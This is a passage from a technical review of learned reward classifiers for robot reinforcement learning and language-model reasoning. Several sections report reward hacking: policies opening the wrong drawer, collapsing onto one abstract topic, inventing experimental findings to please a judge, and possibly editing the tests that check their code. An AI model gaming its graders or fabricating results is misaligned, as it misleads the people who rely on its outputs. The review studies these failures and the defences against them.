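*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) is the closest descendant of the 2020 method. It trains two classifiers alongside a robot policy, using only recorded demonstrations. One separates the expert's actions from the policy's, as in GAIL. The other separates real pairs of instruction and action from swapped ones, and it addresses two of the weaknesses above. The system avoids replacement instructions that are too similar to the original, because the action might still satisfy them, and ones that are too different, because the pair would be too easy to classify. It also creates pairs in which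 both the instruction and the action are new. Some of these may match by chance, so the classifier treats them as unlabelled, with the non-negative loss that Xu and Denil used.

Kondoh and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, with 100 trials per setting. When the task itself changed, average success across the benchmark's four groups of tasks was 25% for cloning, 31% for their system without any swapped examples, and 41% for the full system. When only the objects' positions changed, the averages were 27%, 38% and 41%, so most of that improvement came from parts of the system other than the swapped examples. Adding the unlabelled examples raised success on changed tasks from 36% to about 41% but lowered it on moved objects from 41% to about 38%, though differences this small could be chance.

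Kondoh and colleagues' first classifier still labels all of the policy's actions as negative, including those as good as the expert's. They didn't run an oracle test, so it is unknown how much those labels harm the system's performance.

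## Robots, outside success labels and frozen classifiers

Filters, corrected losses and swapped instructions are all ways to train without knowing whether an attempt succeeded. Engineers who train real robots often do know, because someone usually stands beside the robot to reset the scene and prevent damage, and can see whether the mug is on the coaster. With labels from a person or a sensor, engineers can avoid training the classifier to treat the agent's successes as failures.

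### Asking about the highest-scored state

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, start from a classifier trained once on labelled images and use its log-probability of success as the reward. The policy can exploit such a classifier by reaching states unlike any in the training data, as happened with Xu and Denil's reward models. Preventing this in advance would require examples of failure covering the whole state space.

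Singh and colleagues' remedy, which they call RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), is to ask a person. At fixed intervals, the system shows the user an image of the highest-scoring state since the last question and asks whether it is a success. It adds the labeled image to the training data, whether the answer is yes or no, and trains the classifier further. Exploited states score high, so asking about high-scoring states finds them directly. Singh and colleagues found that the more usual rule, asking about the states the classifier is least sure of, didn't work very well.

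VICE-RAQ combines RAQ with VICE (variational inverse control with events), an earlier method that labels everything the agent does as negative. A "yes" adds the state to the positives, while a "no" changes nothing because the state is already a negative.

Using only camera images, a real robot arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into any free slot on a shelf. The researchers supplied 80 images of success for each task. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials.

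| Task | Practice | Questions | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A "no" answer has no effect in VICE-RAQ, so its advantage over VICE must come from the confirmed successes, unless it is due to chance. On the mug task there were at most 25 of them. They may have helped by making the positives harder to memorise. They were also the agent's own successes, so they may have helped by making the expert's habits less useful for telling the two classes apart. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and ten trials per result is weak evidence. But VICE-RAQ was also best or joint best on three simulated tasks, with five runs per method and only ten initial success images.

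The questions counteract wrong labels but don't remove them, because a confirmed state is added to the positives and also stays among the negatives. Suppose the agent's successes all look alike, make up 60% of its data and resemble none of the 80 original images. The best classifier scores them 0. After 25 confirmations, they make up 24% of the positives, and the best classifier scores them 0.28. The rule also skips a low-scoring success while another state scores higher.

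Correct labels weren't enough on their own either. In simulated door opening, agents rewarded only for true success failed in all but one run, while VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success. Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by training it on blends of two images and blending the labels in the same proportion. This makes the score rise gradually near the goal, and it helped on two of the three simulated tasks.

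### Training the classifier first and freezing it

The fixed classifier scored 0% on all three of those real tasks, but a carefully trained one can work very well. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that trains one success classifier per task before reinforcement learning begins. The policy starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person can take over the arm during an attempt. After one to two and a half hours of practice, robots reached near-perfect success on almost all the tasks, which included fitting a timing belt with two arms.

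*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) builds its reward the same way and describes the data in detail. An operator steers the robot through short rollouts and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down become positives and the rest become negatives, which gives about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. (At ten frames a second, the rate at which the policy acts, that would be seven and a half minutes of recording.) The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a part that is half inserted or crooked, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. During reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The classifier stays frozen, so the agent's later successes can't be added to its training data with the wrong label.

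The table gives success rates over 100 trials. The figures for the memory module are averages over five training runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Task | HIL-SERL | PAKT |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a memory module | 88% | 98% |
| Insert a fixture into a computer tray | 99% | 99% |
| Insert a busbar, which carries power | 85% | 99% |

Both systems used the same kind of frozen classifier, so the differences are not evidence for freezing. PAKT changed how the robot's motors follow the policy's commands and let the operator guide the arm by hand. The results are good evidence that a frozen classifier can be accurate enough to train a policy that hardly ever fails, although the conditions helped. The robot already held the part, started within about two centimetres of a fixed position and had 15 to 20 seconds for a single insertion. An operator also stepped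 in when the robot went off course, so the policy had few chances to reach states unlike those in the classifier's data.

### What a frozen reward leaves open

General-purpose reward models score a video of any robot against any instruction, so nobody can record near misses for every task in advance. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from HIL-SERL's) trained policies on a frozen model of this kind, Robometer. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised its success rate from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which it opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. Policies trained on the simulator's own measure of completion improved by 14 points and opened the wrong drawer hardly any more often than before. On a real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 8%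 before training and 10% for those trained on true completion.

Two common checks would not have revealed this. The success rate rose, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failures were limited to wrong-drawer ones, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers explain the effect with a standard formula. If training maximises reward but penalises distance from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each rollout by

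e^(r/β),

where r is the rollout's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under light training, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. If every rollout received the average for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, close to what happened. So a failure doesn't have to outscore success to spread, as long as it outscores the clumsy failures it replaces.

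This gives engineers a test to use before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and check whether any kind of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. The test was right in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven the team made the prediction before training. Someone has to think of the kind of failure first, though.

Training a success classifier on the simulator's outcome labels also solved the problem. The classifier gave wrong-drawer failures low scores, and policies trained on it succeeded more often without opening the wrong drawer more. This supports PAKT's use of recorded near misses. *Robometer* (2026) reports the same weakness in another model, RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl.

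### Correcting the classifier during practice

Even a small error rate can matter over a long attempt, because a single wrongly accepted frame is enough to end the attempt with a reward. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that a classifier with 95% precision before deployment can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot is practising. Suppose a classifier accepts every success frame in a test set with twice as many failure frames as success frames, and 95% of the frames it accepts are successes. It then also accepts about 2.6% of the failure frames. If its errors were independent, a failed attempt of 150 frames would have a 98% chance of containing at least one false success. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to occur together.

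Zhao and colleagues let the operator correct false positives and false negatives with a foot pedal, and the system retrains the classifier after each correction. This fixes both kinds of error, but only while the operator is watching. Their robots learned eight real tasks, including hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Their ablations removed parts of the policy's objective but kept the pedal, so the pedal's contribution is unknown.

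Recording only the operator's confirmations of success can bring back the original problem. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates a classifier during practice because a fixed one can fail when the lighting changes. Frames that the operator confirms as successes become positives, and all others become provisional negatives, even if the classifier has just rewarded them. This stops the classifier from confirming its own false positives. But if the classifier recognises a success before the operator reacts, that success can enter the data as a failure.

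Zhang and colleagues state this bias openly, in the terms of positive-unlabelled learning. The chance that the operator confirms a frame is

q · (the chance that it is a success),

where q is the share of successes that the operator confirms. If q is 0.6 for every kind of success, the best score for a success is 0.6 before any reweighting, and successes still rank above failures. If the operator confirms some kinds less often than others, the ranking can change too. The system accepts a new classifier only if it passes a test on held-out data, but the test uses the same one-sided labels, so it can't detect the bias. On six real tasks, the updated classifier came back into agreement with the operator's confirmations after the lighting changed, while a fixed one stayed poorly aligned. This is evidence that updating follows the operator, which isn't quite the same as recognising success.

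### Learning from attempts with a known outcome

A reward of 0 or 1 also gives the policy little guidance before it reaches the goal. *RoboReward* found that policies trained with a learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse than those trained with learned estimates of progress, which did nearly as well as those trained with the true reward.

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a graded reward from final outcomes. Their model estimates the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed, given what has happened so far. If half of the attempts that lift a carrot go on to succeed, a frame with the carrot in the air should score about 0.5. For the last frame of an attempt, the training target is the known outcome, normally 1 or 0. For every earlier frame, the target is the prediction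 that a slowly updated copy of the model makes for the next frame, so the outcome gradually influences the estimates for earlier frames. At each step, the policy receives the estimated probability minus 1 as its reward, which avoids GAIL's incentive to drag out an attempt.

The labels depend on the outcome, not on who produced it, so a completed task should score 1 no matter how often the agent succeeds. The scores of earlier frames, however, depend on the policy that produced the data. When a carrot lay at the edge of the robot's reach, the original policy succeeded in one trial out of five, so a model trained on its attempts should score that starting position at about 0.2. A later policy succeeded in all five trials. This is a good reason to keep updating the reward model, since an old one can undervalue a promising situation that an earlier policy handled badly.

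Wu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor or place one shuttlecock on top of another. They collected 50 attempts, trained the reward model, improved the policy, and repeated the cycle with 50 new attempts. For comparison, they trained a reward model once on the same 100 attempts and used it to improve the original policy. The table gives successes out of 50 trials.

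| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32 | 30 |
| Updated reward, first cycle | 35 | 38 |
| Updated reward, second cycle | 42 | 43 |
| Reward trained once | 36 | 39 |

The updated reward did better on both tasks, with 85 successes out of 100 against 75, but a difference of this size could be due to chance. The systems also differed in more than the reward, because only the updated one trained its policy in two stages. The results are therefore stronger evidence that outcome labels work than that the reward needs to be updated.

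Wu and colleagues treat near misses in the opposite way to PAKT. They give a failed attempt partial credit based on how closely it resembles the successes, since some attempts fail only because time runs out. That seems reasonable when the robot is just slow, but risky when it opens the wrong drawer in a way that otherwise looks like a success.

### What the labels cost

With a frozen classifier, people do most of the work before training. The classifier can't drift, but its errors remain until someone notices them, and a new lamp or an unfamiliar object may require another round of recording. Outcome labels spread the work over training. Wu and colleagues needed 100 labels per task, and Singh and colleagues asked for labels on fewer than 0.5% of the states the robot visited. Labelling every attempt takes much longer. One training run in *CriticHack* contained 5,040 attempts, which would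 take a person 14 hours to label at ten seconds each.

A sensor can judge success instead of a person, but it usually has to suit the task. Singh and colleagues mention earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. In systems like HIL-SERL, an operator already supervises the robot, so labelling success takes little more than pressing a button. Human labelling would take far more effort for robots that practise unattended. None of these studies compares the approaches on the same task with equal human effort, so it isn't known which needs the least.

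Verdicts also become less informative as the policy improves. At a success rate of 99%, a hundred new attempts contain about one failure, which is too few to train a classifier to recognize failure. The training data then has to include old failures or new ones produced on purpose, as PAKT's operators did.

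## Language models trained from expert answers

Much of the work people want from language models is harder to label than a robot's insertion task, where an operator can see whether the part is in its slot. But good examples of this work are plentiful. Funding agencies publish the abstracts of grants they award, and question-and-answer sites show which replies readers rated highly. In 2025, researchers therefore returned to training a reward classifier alongside the policy, this time using language models for both.

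By then, the standard way to teach a language model to reason was to let it write out its working and reward it if a verifier accepted the final answer. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. For other tasks, a fixed language model can grade answers against written criteria, but good criteria are hard to write and the policy can learn to exploit the grader.

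*Supervised fine-tuning*, the language-model form of behavioural cloning, needs only the examples. However, a good answer rarely comes with the reasoning that produced it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that a reasoning model's probability of giving answer a to question q is a sum over every piece of reasoning z that could lead there:

π(a | q) = Σ_z π(a, z | q).

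There are far too many possible pieces of reasoning to compute this sum. Reinforcement learning avoids computing it, because the policy generates its own reasoning and training reinforces the reasoning that led to a well-scored answer. The systems described here all use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

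### R-AIRL and the expert's reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the R-AIRL method in October 2025. Its demonstrations include the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. The classifier is a language model adapted to score individual tokens (words or parts of words). The reward for a scored token is log D − log(1 − D), as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

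The researchers compared three versions of the reward. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version scores every fifteenth token, and the dense version scores every token. Each version averages the rewards over the whole text, so GRPO still raises or lowers the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer together.

Before joint training, the classifier trains alone for 250 steps on the demonstrations and the starting policy's answers. The policy then trains for 400 steps, with three classifier updates per policy update. The warm-up keeps the policy from learning from an untrained classifier, though it presumably also removes some of the early false positives that may have helped AGILE.

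The revised method labels the classifier's examples differently from GAIL. The policy's reasoning counts as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are the policy's other attempts and expert solutions that the researchers corrupted, for example by changing a number or swapping a plus for a minus.

The researchers tested these labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model. The trained policy solved 31% of the problems when all its attempts counted as negatives, and 56% when matching attempts counted as positives. The chance that the classifier scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one also rose, from 62% to 77%. Adding the spoiled solutions raised this to as much as 85% but hardly changed the policy's accuracy.

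This result has the same ambiguity as Żołna and colleagues' oracle filtering, because the classifier also learned which attempts were correct. On a maths problem with a single numerical answer, comparing the policy's answer with the expert's shows whether it is correct, as a verifier would. The result is therefore good evidence that GAIL's labels can seriously harm language models, but R-AIRL's labels are much less informative when two good answers can look different.

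The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The last column is for policies trained on a reward for correct answers.

| Test and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
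| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |

Across three models and three tests, the best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but the correctness reward beat R-AIRL in all nine. The version with the sparse reward was usually the best of the three versions. With the denser rewards, the learned reward sometimes rose during training while accuracy didn't. The researchers attribute this to the number of separate scores, each of which the classifier can get wrong. They also warn that a classifier accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if the policy's accuracy is rising too.

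A classifier can fail as a training reward and still be useful for choosing among finished answers. After training on the classifier's dense reward, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 38.4% of the GSM8K problems. When the same classifier picked the best of 16 answers from that policy, the figure rose to 55.7%. Choosing among 16 answers gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit the classifier than hundreds of training steps do.

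### RARO and the option of a tie

Cai and colleagues designed RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) to need only questions and expert answers. They published it in November 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. In their first design, a critic read one answer, reasoned about it in writing and labeled it "expert" or "policy". The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy received a reward of 1 when the critic labeled its answer "expert".

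They found this unstable. As the policy approaches the expert, the critic has nothing to compare an answer with, so it gives equally good answers a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Training then pushes the policy in random directions.

RARO's critic instead sees the policy's answer and the expert's answer to the same question, without being told which is which. It picks the better one or declares a tie. The rewards are

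critic: [picks the expert's answer] + τ_crit · [declares a tie]

policy: [critic picks the policy's answer] + τ_pol · [declares a tie],

where a square bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not, as in AGILE's objective. In the mathematical tasks, τ_crit was 0.55 and τ_pol was 0.6.

For example, the task might be to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The expert's answer is (45 − 23) + (20 / 10), and the policy's is (20 / 10) + (45 − 23). If the critic can't tell which answer is the expert's, it receives an average reward of 0.5 for picking one and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so training favours the tie. The policy then receives 0.6 every time. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group are equally good, their rewards all equal the group's average and the policy doesn't change. Without the tie option, about half of the answers would receive 1 and the rest 0, and training would make about eight answers less likely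 even though they are as good as the others.

If the policy instead writes (20 + 45 × 2) − 23, which is 87, a critic that does the arithmetic picks the expert's answer and the policy gets a reward of 0. The reward for a right answer is therefore 0.6 higher than for a wrong one, and this gap doesn't shrink as the policy improves.

The tie option still leaves the incentive behind GAIL's wrong labels. The critic gets its highest reward for identifying the expert's answer, so calling a tie gives it a higher expected reward only when its chance of identifying that answer is below 55%. If the expert's habits of notation let the critic identify the expert's answer 70% of the time, its average reward for picking that answer is 0.7. The policy's equally good answers then get an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

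RARO uses one language model as both the policy and the critic, with a different prompt for each role, and a single update trains it on both. Half of the critic's training pairs contain the policy's latest answers, and the other half come from a *replay buffer* that stores all the policy's earlier answers. Without old examples, the critic stops recognising tricks that the policy no longer uses, and the policy can then return to them.

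### How well RARO worked

On puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, RARO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 2.0% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning reached 40.7%, and training with a verifier reached 57.7%. The next table gives accuracy on DeepMath, a broad collection of maths problems. The third column shows the best result from four other methods that use no verifier. At all three model sizes, the best of these was a method that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable.

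| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Best other method | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 55–60% of the improvement that training with a verifier did. Each RARO training step took 15–32% longer than a step with a verifier, and on the number puzzles RARO also needed more steps.

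The researchers also trained models to write poems, using about 40,000 published poems as expert answers. GPT-5 picked the 7-billion-parameter model's poem over the published one for 25.0% of the test prompts, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative method at that size. The rewards of both the policy and the critic swung up and down during training. One possible reason is that τ_crit was 0.5, the same as the expected reward for guessing at random, so declaring a tie between equally good poems did not raise the critic's expected reward. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the swings reflect real ambiguity about which poem is better or only unstable training.

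They then removed one component at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Ties settle at about 70% of verdicts |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4% | Not described |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Not described |
| Single answers instead of pairs | 36.9% | The policy's reward varies much more |
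| Critic gives verdicts without reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declares a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Rewards swing after about 300 steps, then the critic declares only ties |

The two versions at the bottom did no better than fine-tuning, which reached 35.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point drop without the tie could be due to chance. The evidence for pairs is somewhat stronger, because without them accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the reward became visibly noisier.

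A tie rate of 70% is surprisingly high for a policy that answers about 40% of the test questions correctly. Unless the policy was much more accurate in training, the critic must have declared ties between the expert's right answers and many wrong ones, and each tie gave the policy a reward of 0.6. These false positives may partly explain why RARO fell short of the verifier.

### RAL, a separate judge for single answers

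In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (October 2026) returned to judging one answer at a time. Their method, RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), trains the policy and the judge as separate language models, so the judge can be much larger.

The judge is given the question and the final answer but not the policy's reasoning. Without reasoning first, it outputs a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is D itself, the probability the judge gives to A. As in GAIL, every generated answer is labelled negative, even if it is right. Kou and colleagues' distillation method, by contrast, leaves such answers unlabelled. Badly formatted answers get a reward of 0 and are excluded from the judge's training data.

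With an ideal judge, the policy's average reward is

Σ p_expert · p_agent / (p_expert + p_agent),

summed over all possible answers. This reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the references. The reward also stays between 0 and 1, whereas R-AIRL's logarithms have no limit unless the system clips them.

The other components are there to keep training stable:

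- **A gate.** After a warm-up, the system skips the judge's update if the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. In runs with a limit on skipping, it updates the judge anyway after 20 or 50 skips in a row.
- **Replayed answers.** A third of the judge's training examples come from the policy's last 500 batches and the matching references.
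- **Averaged weights.** A second copy of the judge computes the rewards. At each synchronisation it keeps 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the copy in training, so a change needs about 140 synchronisations to come halfway through.

Bou and colleagues used the gate throughout, but the replayed answers and averaged weights only in their last experiment, on grant abstracts.

They first chose three tasks whose answers a program can check, but did not use the program's results in RAL's rewards. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, writing a line of code that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target (called Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from its structure written as text. For example, ethanol's structure is written CCO, and its formula is C2H6O. The policies for these tasks had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. The last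 column gives the size of the largest judge in brackets.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Verifier | RAL, judge the same size as the policy | RAL, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32 billion) |
| Molecular formulas | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32 billion) |

RAL with a large judge matched the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its small leads are within the margin of error, which is about two points on each figure, and it trained for longer than the verifier run. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, in which a readable but wrong submission earns 0.2. If all the failures were readable, RAL solved about 85% of the puzzles and the verifier run about 82%.

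The researchers also tested each method regularly during training and reported its best result. Cai and colleagues and the R-AIRL researchers likewise used a measure of true success to choose which version of the policy to keep. A user without a verifier would need another way to choose, as would AGILE's users.

### A judge near chance can still be useful

On multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but it still gave lower scores to answers with larger errors. The formula for the ideal judge shows how both can happen. Each question has only one right answer, so the policy's right answers are identical to the references. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the ideal judge scores right answers 1/1.95, or about 0.51, and wrong answers 0. It classifies every right answer as a reference, so it misclassifies nearly all of the policy's answers. Its overall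 accuracy is only 52.5%, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

GRPO also helps, because RAL's version divides each answer's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are right and score 0.51, and two are wrong and score 0.47. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.017, so the right answers get a push of +0.58 and the wrong ones get −1.73. Scores of 1 and 0 from a perfect verifier would produce the same pushes. Rewards can therefore approach 1/2 without weakening training, as long as right answers still score a little higher than wrong ones.

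Dividing by a small spread in scores also magnifies meaningless differences. This does little harm in multiplication problems, where identical right answers get identical scores. But two good poems or abstracts are never identical, so even when every answer in a group is equally good, the division turns slight differences in score into full-sized updates to the policy.

On Countdown-Code, the judge's accuracy stayed above chance. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a puzzle can have several right answers. The references came from GPT-5.5, and the policy may tend to give different ones. For example, 3 × 5 + 9 and 9 + 3 × 5 both make 24. Suppose GPT-5.5 puts the multiplication first in 75% of its answers. The policy is right 88% of the time and puts the multiplication first in 25% of its right answers. The ideal judge then gives 0.77 to correct answers with the multiplication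 first and 0.27 to the other correct answers.

The second kind would get no reward under AGILE's threshold. RAL's graded reward still ranks it above a wrong answer, provided the judge scores wrong answers below 0.27, so training mainly moves the policy towards GPT-5.5's way of writing. But if the judge recognises style more easily than correctness, a wrong expression in GPT-5.5's style could get a higher reward than a right one in the policy's own style.

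Almost no policies tried to cheat on this task by editing the test that checks their code. This isn't strong evidence that RAL resists cheating, because the judge's input stated whether the policy had changed the test, and the references never change it.

### Where plain fine-tuning won

On molecular formulas, fine-tuning reached 0.945, far above RAL's 0.816 and the verifier's 0.679. The fine-tuned models in these comparisons answered directly, without written reasoning, which worked very badly for multiplying four-digit numbers but evidently works well for counting atoms. Fine-tuning on reference answers is much simpler than joint training, so it makes sense to try it first.

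The result is more interesting as a comparison between rewards. The policy started out less accurate on this task than on the others, and a verifier gives no guidance when all the answers in a group are wrong. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer. The judge can still score a formula one hydrogen atom short above one ten short. Bou and colleagues observed that far more groups produced a usable signal under RAL, which fits this explanation. The learned reward's partial credit for wrong answers may also have helped here, as Bahdanau and colleagues suspected AGILE's false positives did.

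### Why the size of the judge matters

On all three tasks, a larger judge produced a better policy. The difference was greatest on Countdown-Code, where smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse as training went on. A 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifier, and the judge that overtook the verifier was 19 times the size of the policy. On multiplication, the larger judges' scores followed the size of the error more closely.

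This seems to contradict the earlier evidence from robots, where smaller or more restricted classifiers often worked better. But as Żołna and colleagues warned, an irrelevant feature may be easier for a very small network to learn than the relevant one. For example, the length or layout of an answer is easier to recognise than whether its arithmetic is right. A large pretrained language model has a better chance of using the harder feature, especially since RAL's judge has to decide without writing out its reasoning. Bou and colleagues expect that as the policy learns to match the easy features, they will stop distinguishing its answers from the expert's, which will push the judge towards deeper features.

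That process needs a judge that can find the deeper features. A large judge takes a lot of compute to train, but it isn't needed once the policy is finished.

### Writing without a right answer

For open-ended writing, the researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter model for "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract", without naming a field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. After training with a judge that was trained jointly with the model, nearly all of the model's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as before training.

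For comparison, they trained the same model against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge received a real abstract beside each generated one, and its prompt stated that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward still rose steadily while its writing narrowed to one topic. In the final sample, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical topic. A judge trained on those abstracts as negatives would soon have learned to reject them, so this is good evidence for retraining the judge when the policy can find a weakness in a fixed one. The two judges also differed in other ways, including their size and whether they compared pairs.

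The last experiment used titles and abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote an abstract to fit a given title, and a 235-billion-parameter model acted as the judge. Evaluators then saw the title, the real abstract and a generated one, and tried to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

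| Writer of the generated abstract | Biomedical researchers fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| The 32-billion-parameter model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| The same model after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The improvement is clear when language models were the judges. Human judges already found the model harder to detect than the larger models before it was trained with RAL. The rise from 44% to 55% with human judges could be due to chance, because the second figure has a margin of error of nine points.

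These results measure how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones, not how good they are. The policy received only the title, yet its later abstracts included preliminary findings. One described a fictitious experiment in which the team's nanomedicine worked in mice with kidney injuries. Real grant abstracts often report such findings, so the judge's reward encouraged the policy to invent them. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving both the policy and the judge real results.

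Training also remained unstable. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, and the policy's success at fooling outside evaluators fluctuated too. The judge's accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high, which suggests that it could still detect the policy's old strategies and that the swings came from new ones.

### Adding a check for correctness

When a verifier is available, a learned reward can supplement it. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, trained a classifier to score each step of a solution and combined its reward with a verifier's. The policy maximises

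λ · (objective from the learned step rewards) + (1 − λ) · (objective from correct final answers).

The positives here are the policy's own earlier solutions that reached the right answer. This addresses one of the main problems with expert examples, which is that the classifier can identify them by the expert's style. The positives and negatives now come from nearly the same model, so the policy's own way of solving problems appears among the positives too. However, new solutions are still labeled as negatives even when they are correct.

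Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the average score on eight tests of maths, science and programming from 48.9% to 57.5%. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the policy solved 76.6% with the verifier's reward alone, 79.4% with the learned reward alone and 80.2% with the two weighted equally. The equal weighting solved 18 more problems than the verifier's reward alone, but only four more than the learned reward alone. Even when the learned reward was used alone, a verifier had to select its positive examples, so Jin and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with checkable answers.

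Damani and colleagues took a different approach in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). Their method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards, as Bou and colleagues describe it:

reward = V · D,

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earns nothing, however much it resembles the expert's, and a right answer always earns something. A judge that dislikes the policy's style can therefore lower the reward for success but can't put it below the reward for failure. When the two objectives are added, as in AIRL-S, a polished wrong solution can in principle get a stronger push than a clumsy right one.

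Bou and colleagues tried the product with judges the same size as their policies. It scored 0.925 on multiplication and 0.854 on Countdown-Code, about the same as the verifier alone. On molecular formulas it scored 0.776 against the verifier's 0.679. This gap is puzzling because the judge gives identical right answers identical scores and wrong ones get 0, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two rewards should train the policy in almost the same way. Either the judge was rewarding small differences in how the policy wrote correct formulas, or chance alone can make training runs on this task differ by ten points. If the gap is due to chance, RAL's advantage over the verifier on this task is also less certain than it looks.

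### Single answers or pairs?

Cai and colleagues concluded that a critic needs to compare pairs of answers, because judging single answers becomes guesswork as the policy approaches the expert. Bou and colleagues used a critic that judges single answers, and it matched a verifier. Several differences in set-up could explain the disagreement, but nobody has compared the two designs with everything else equal.

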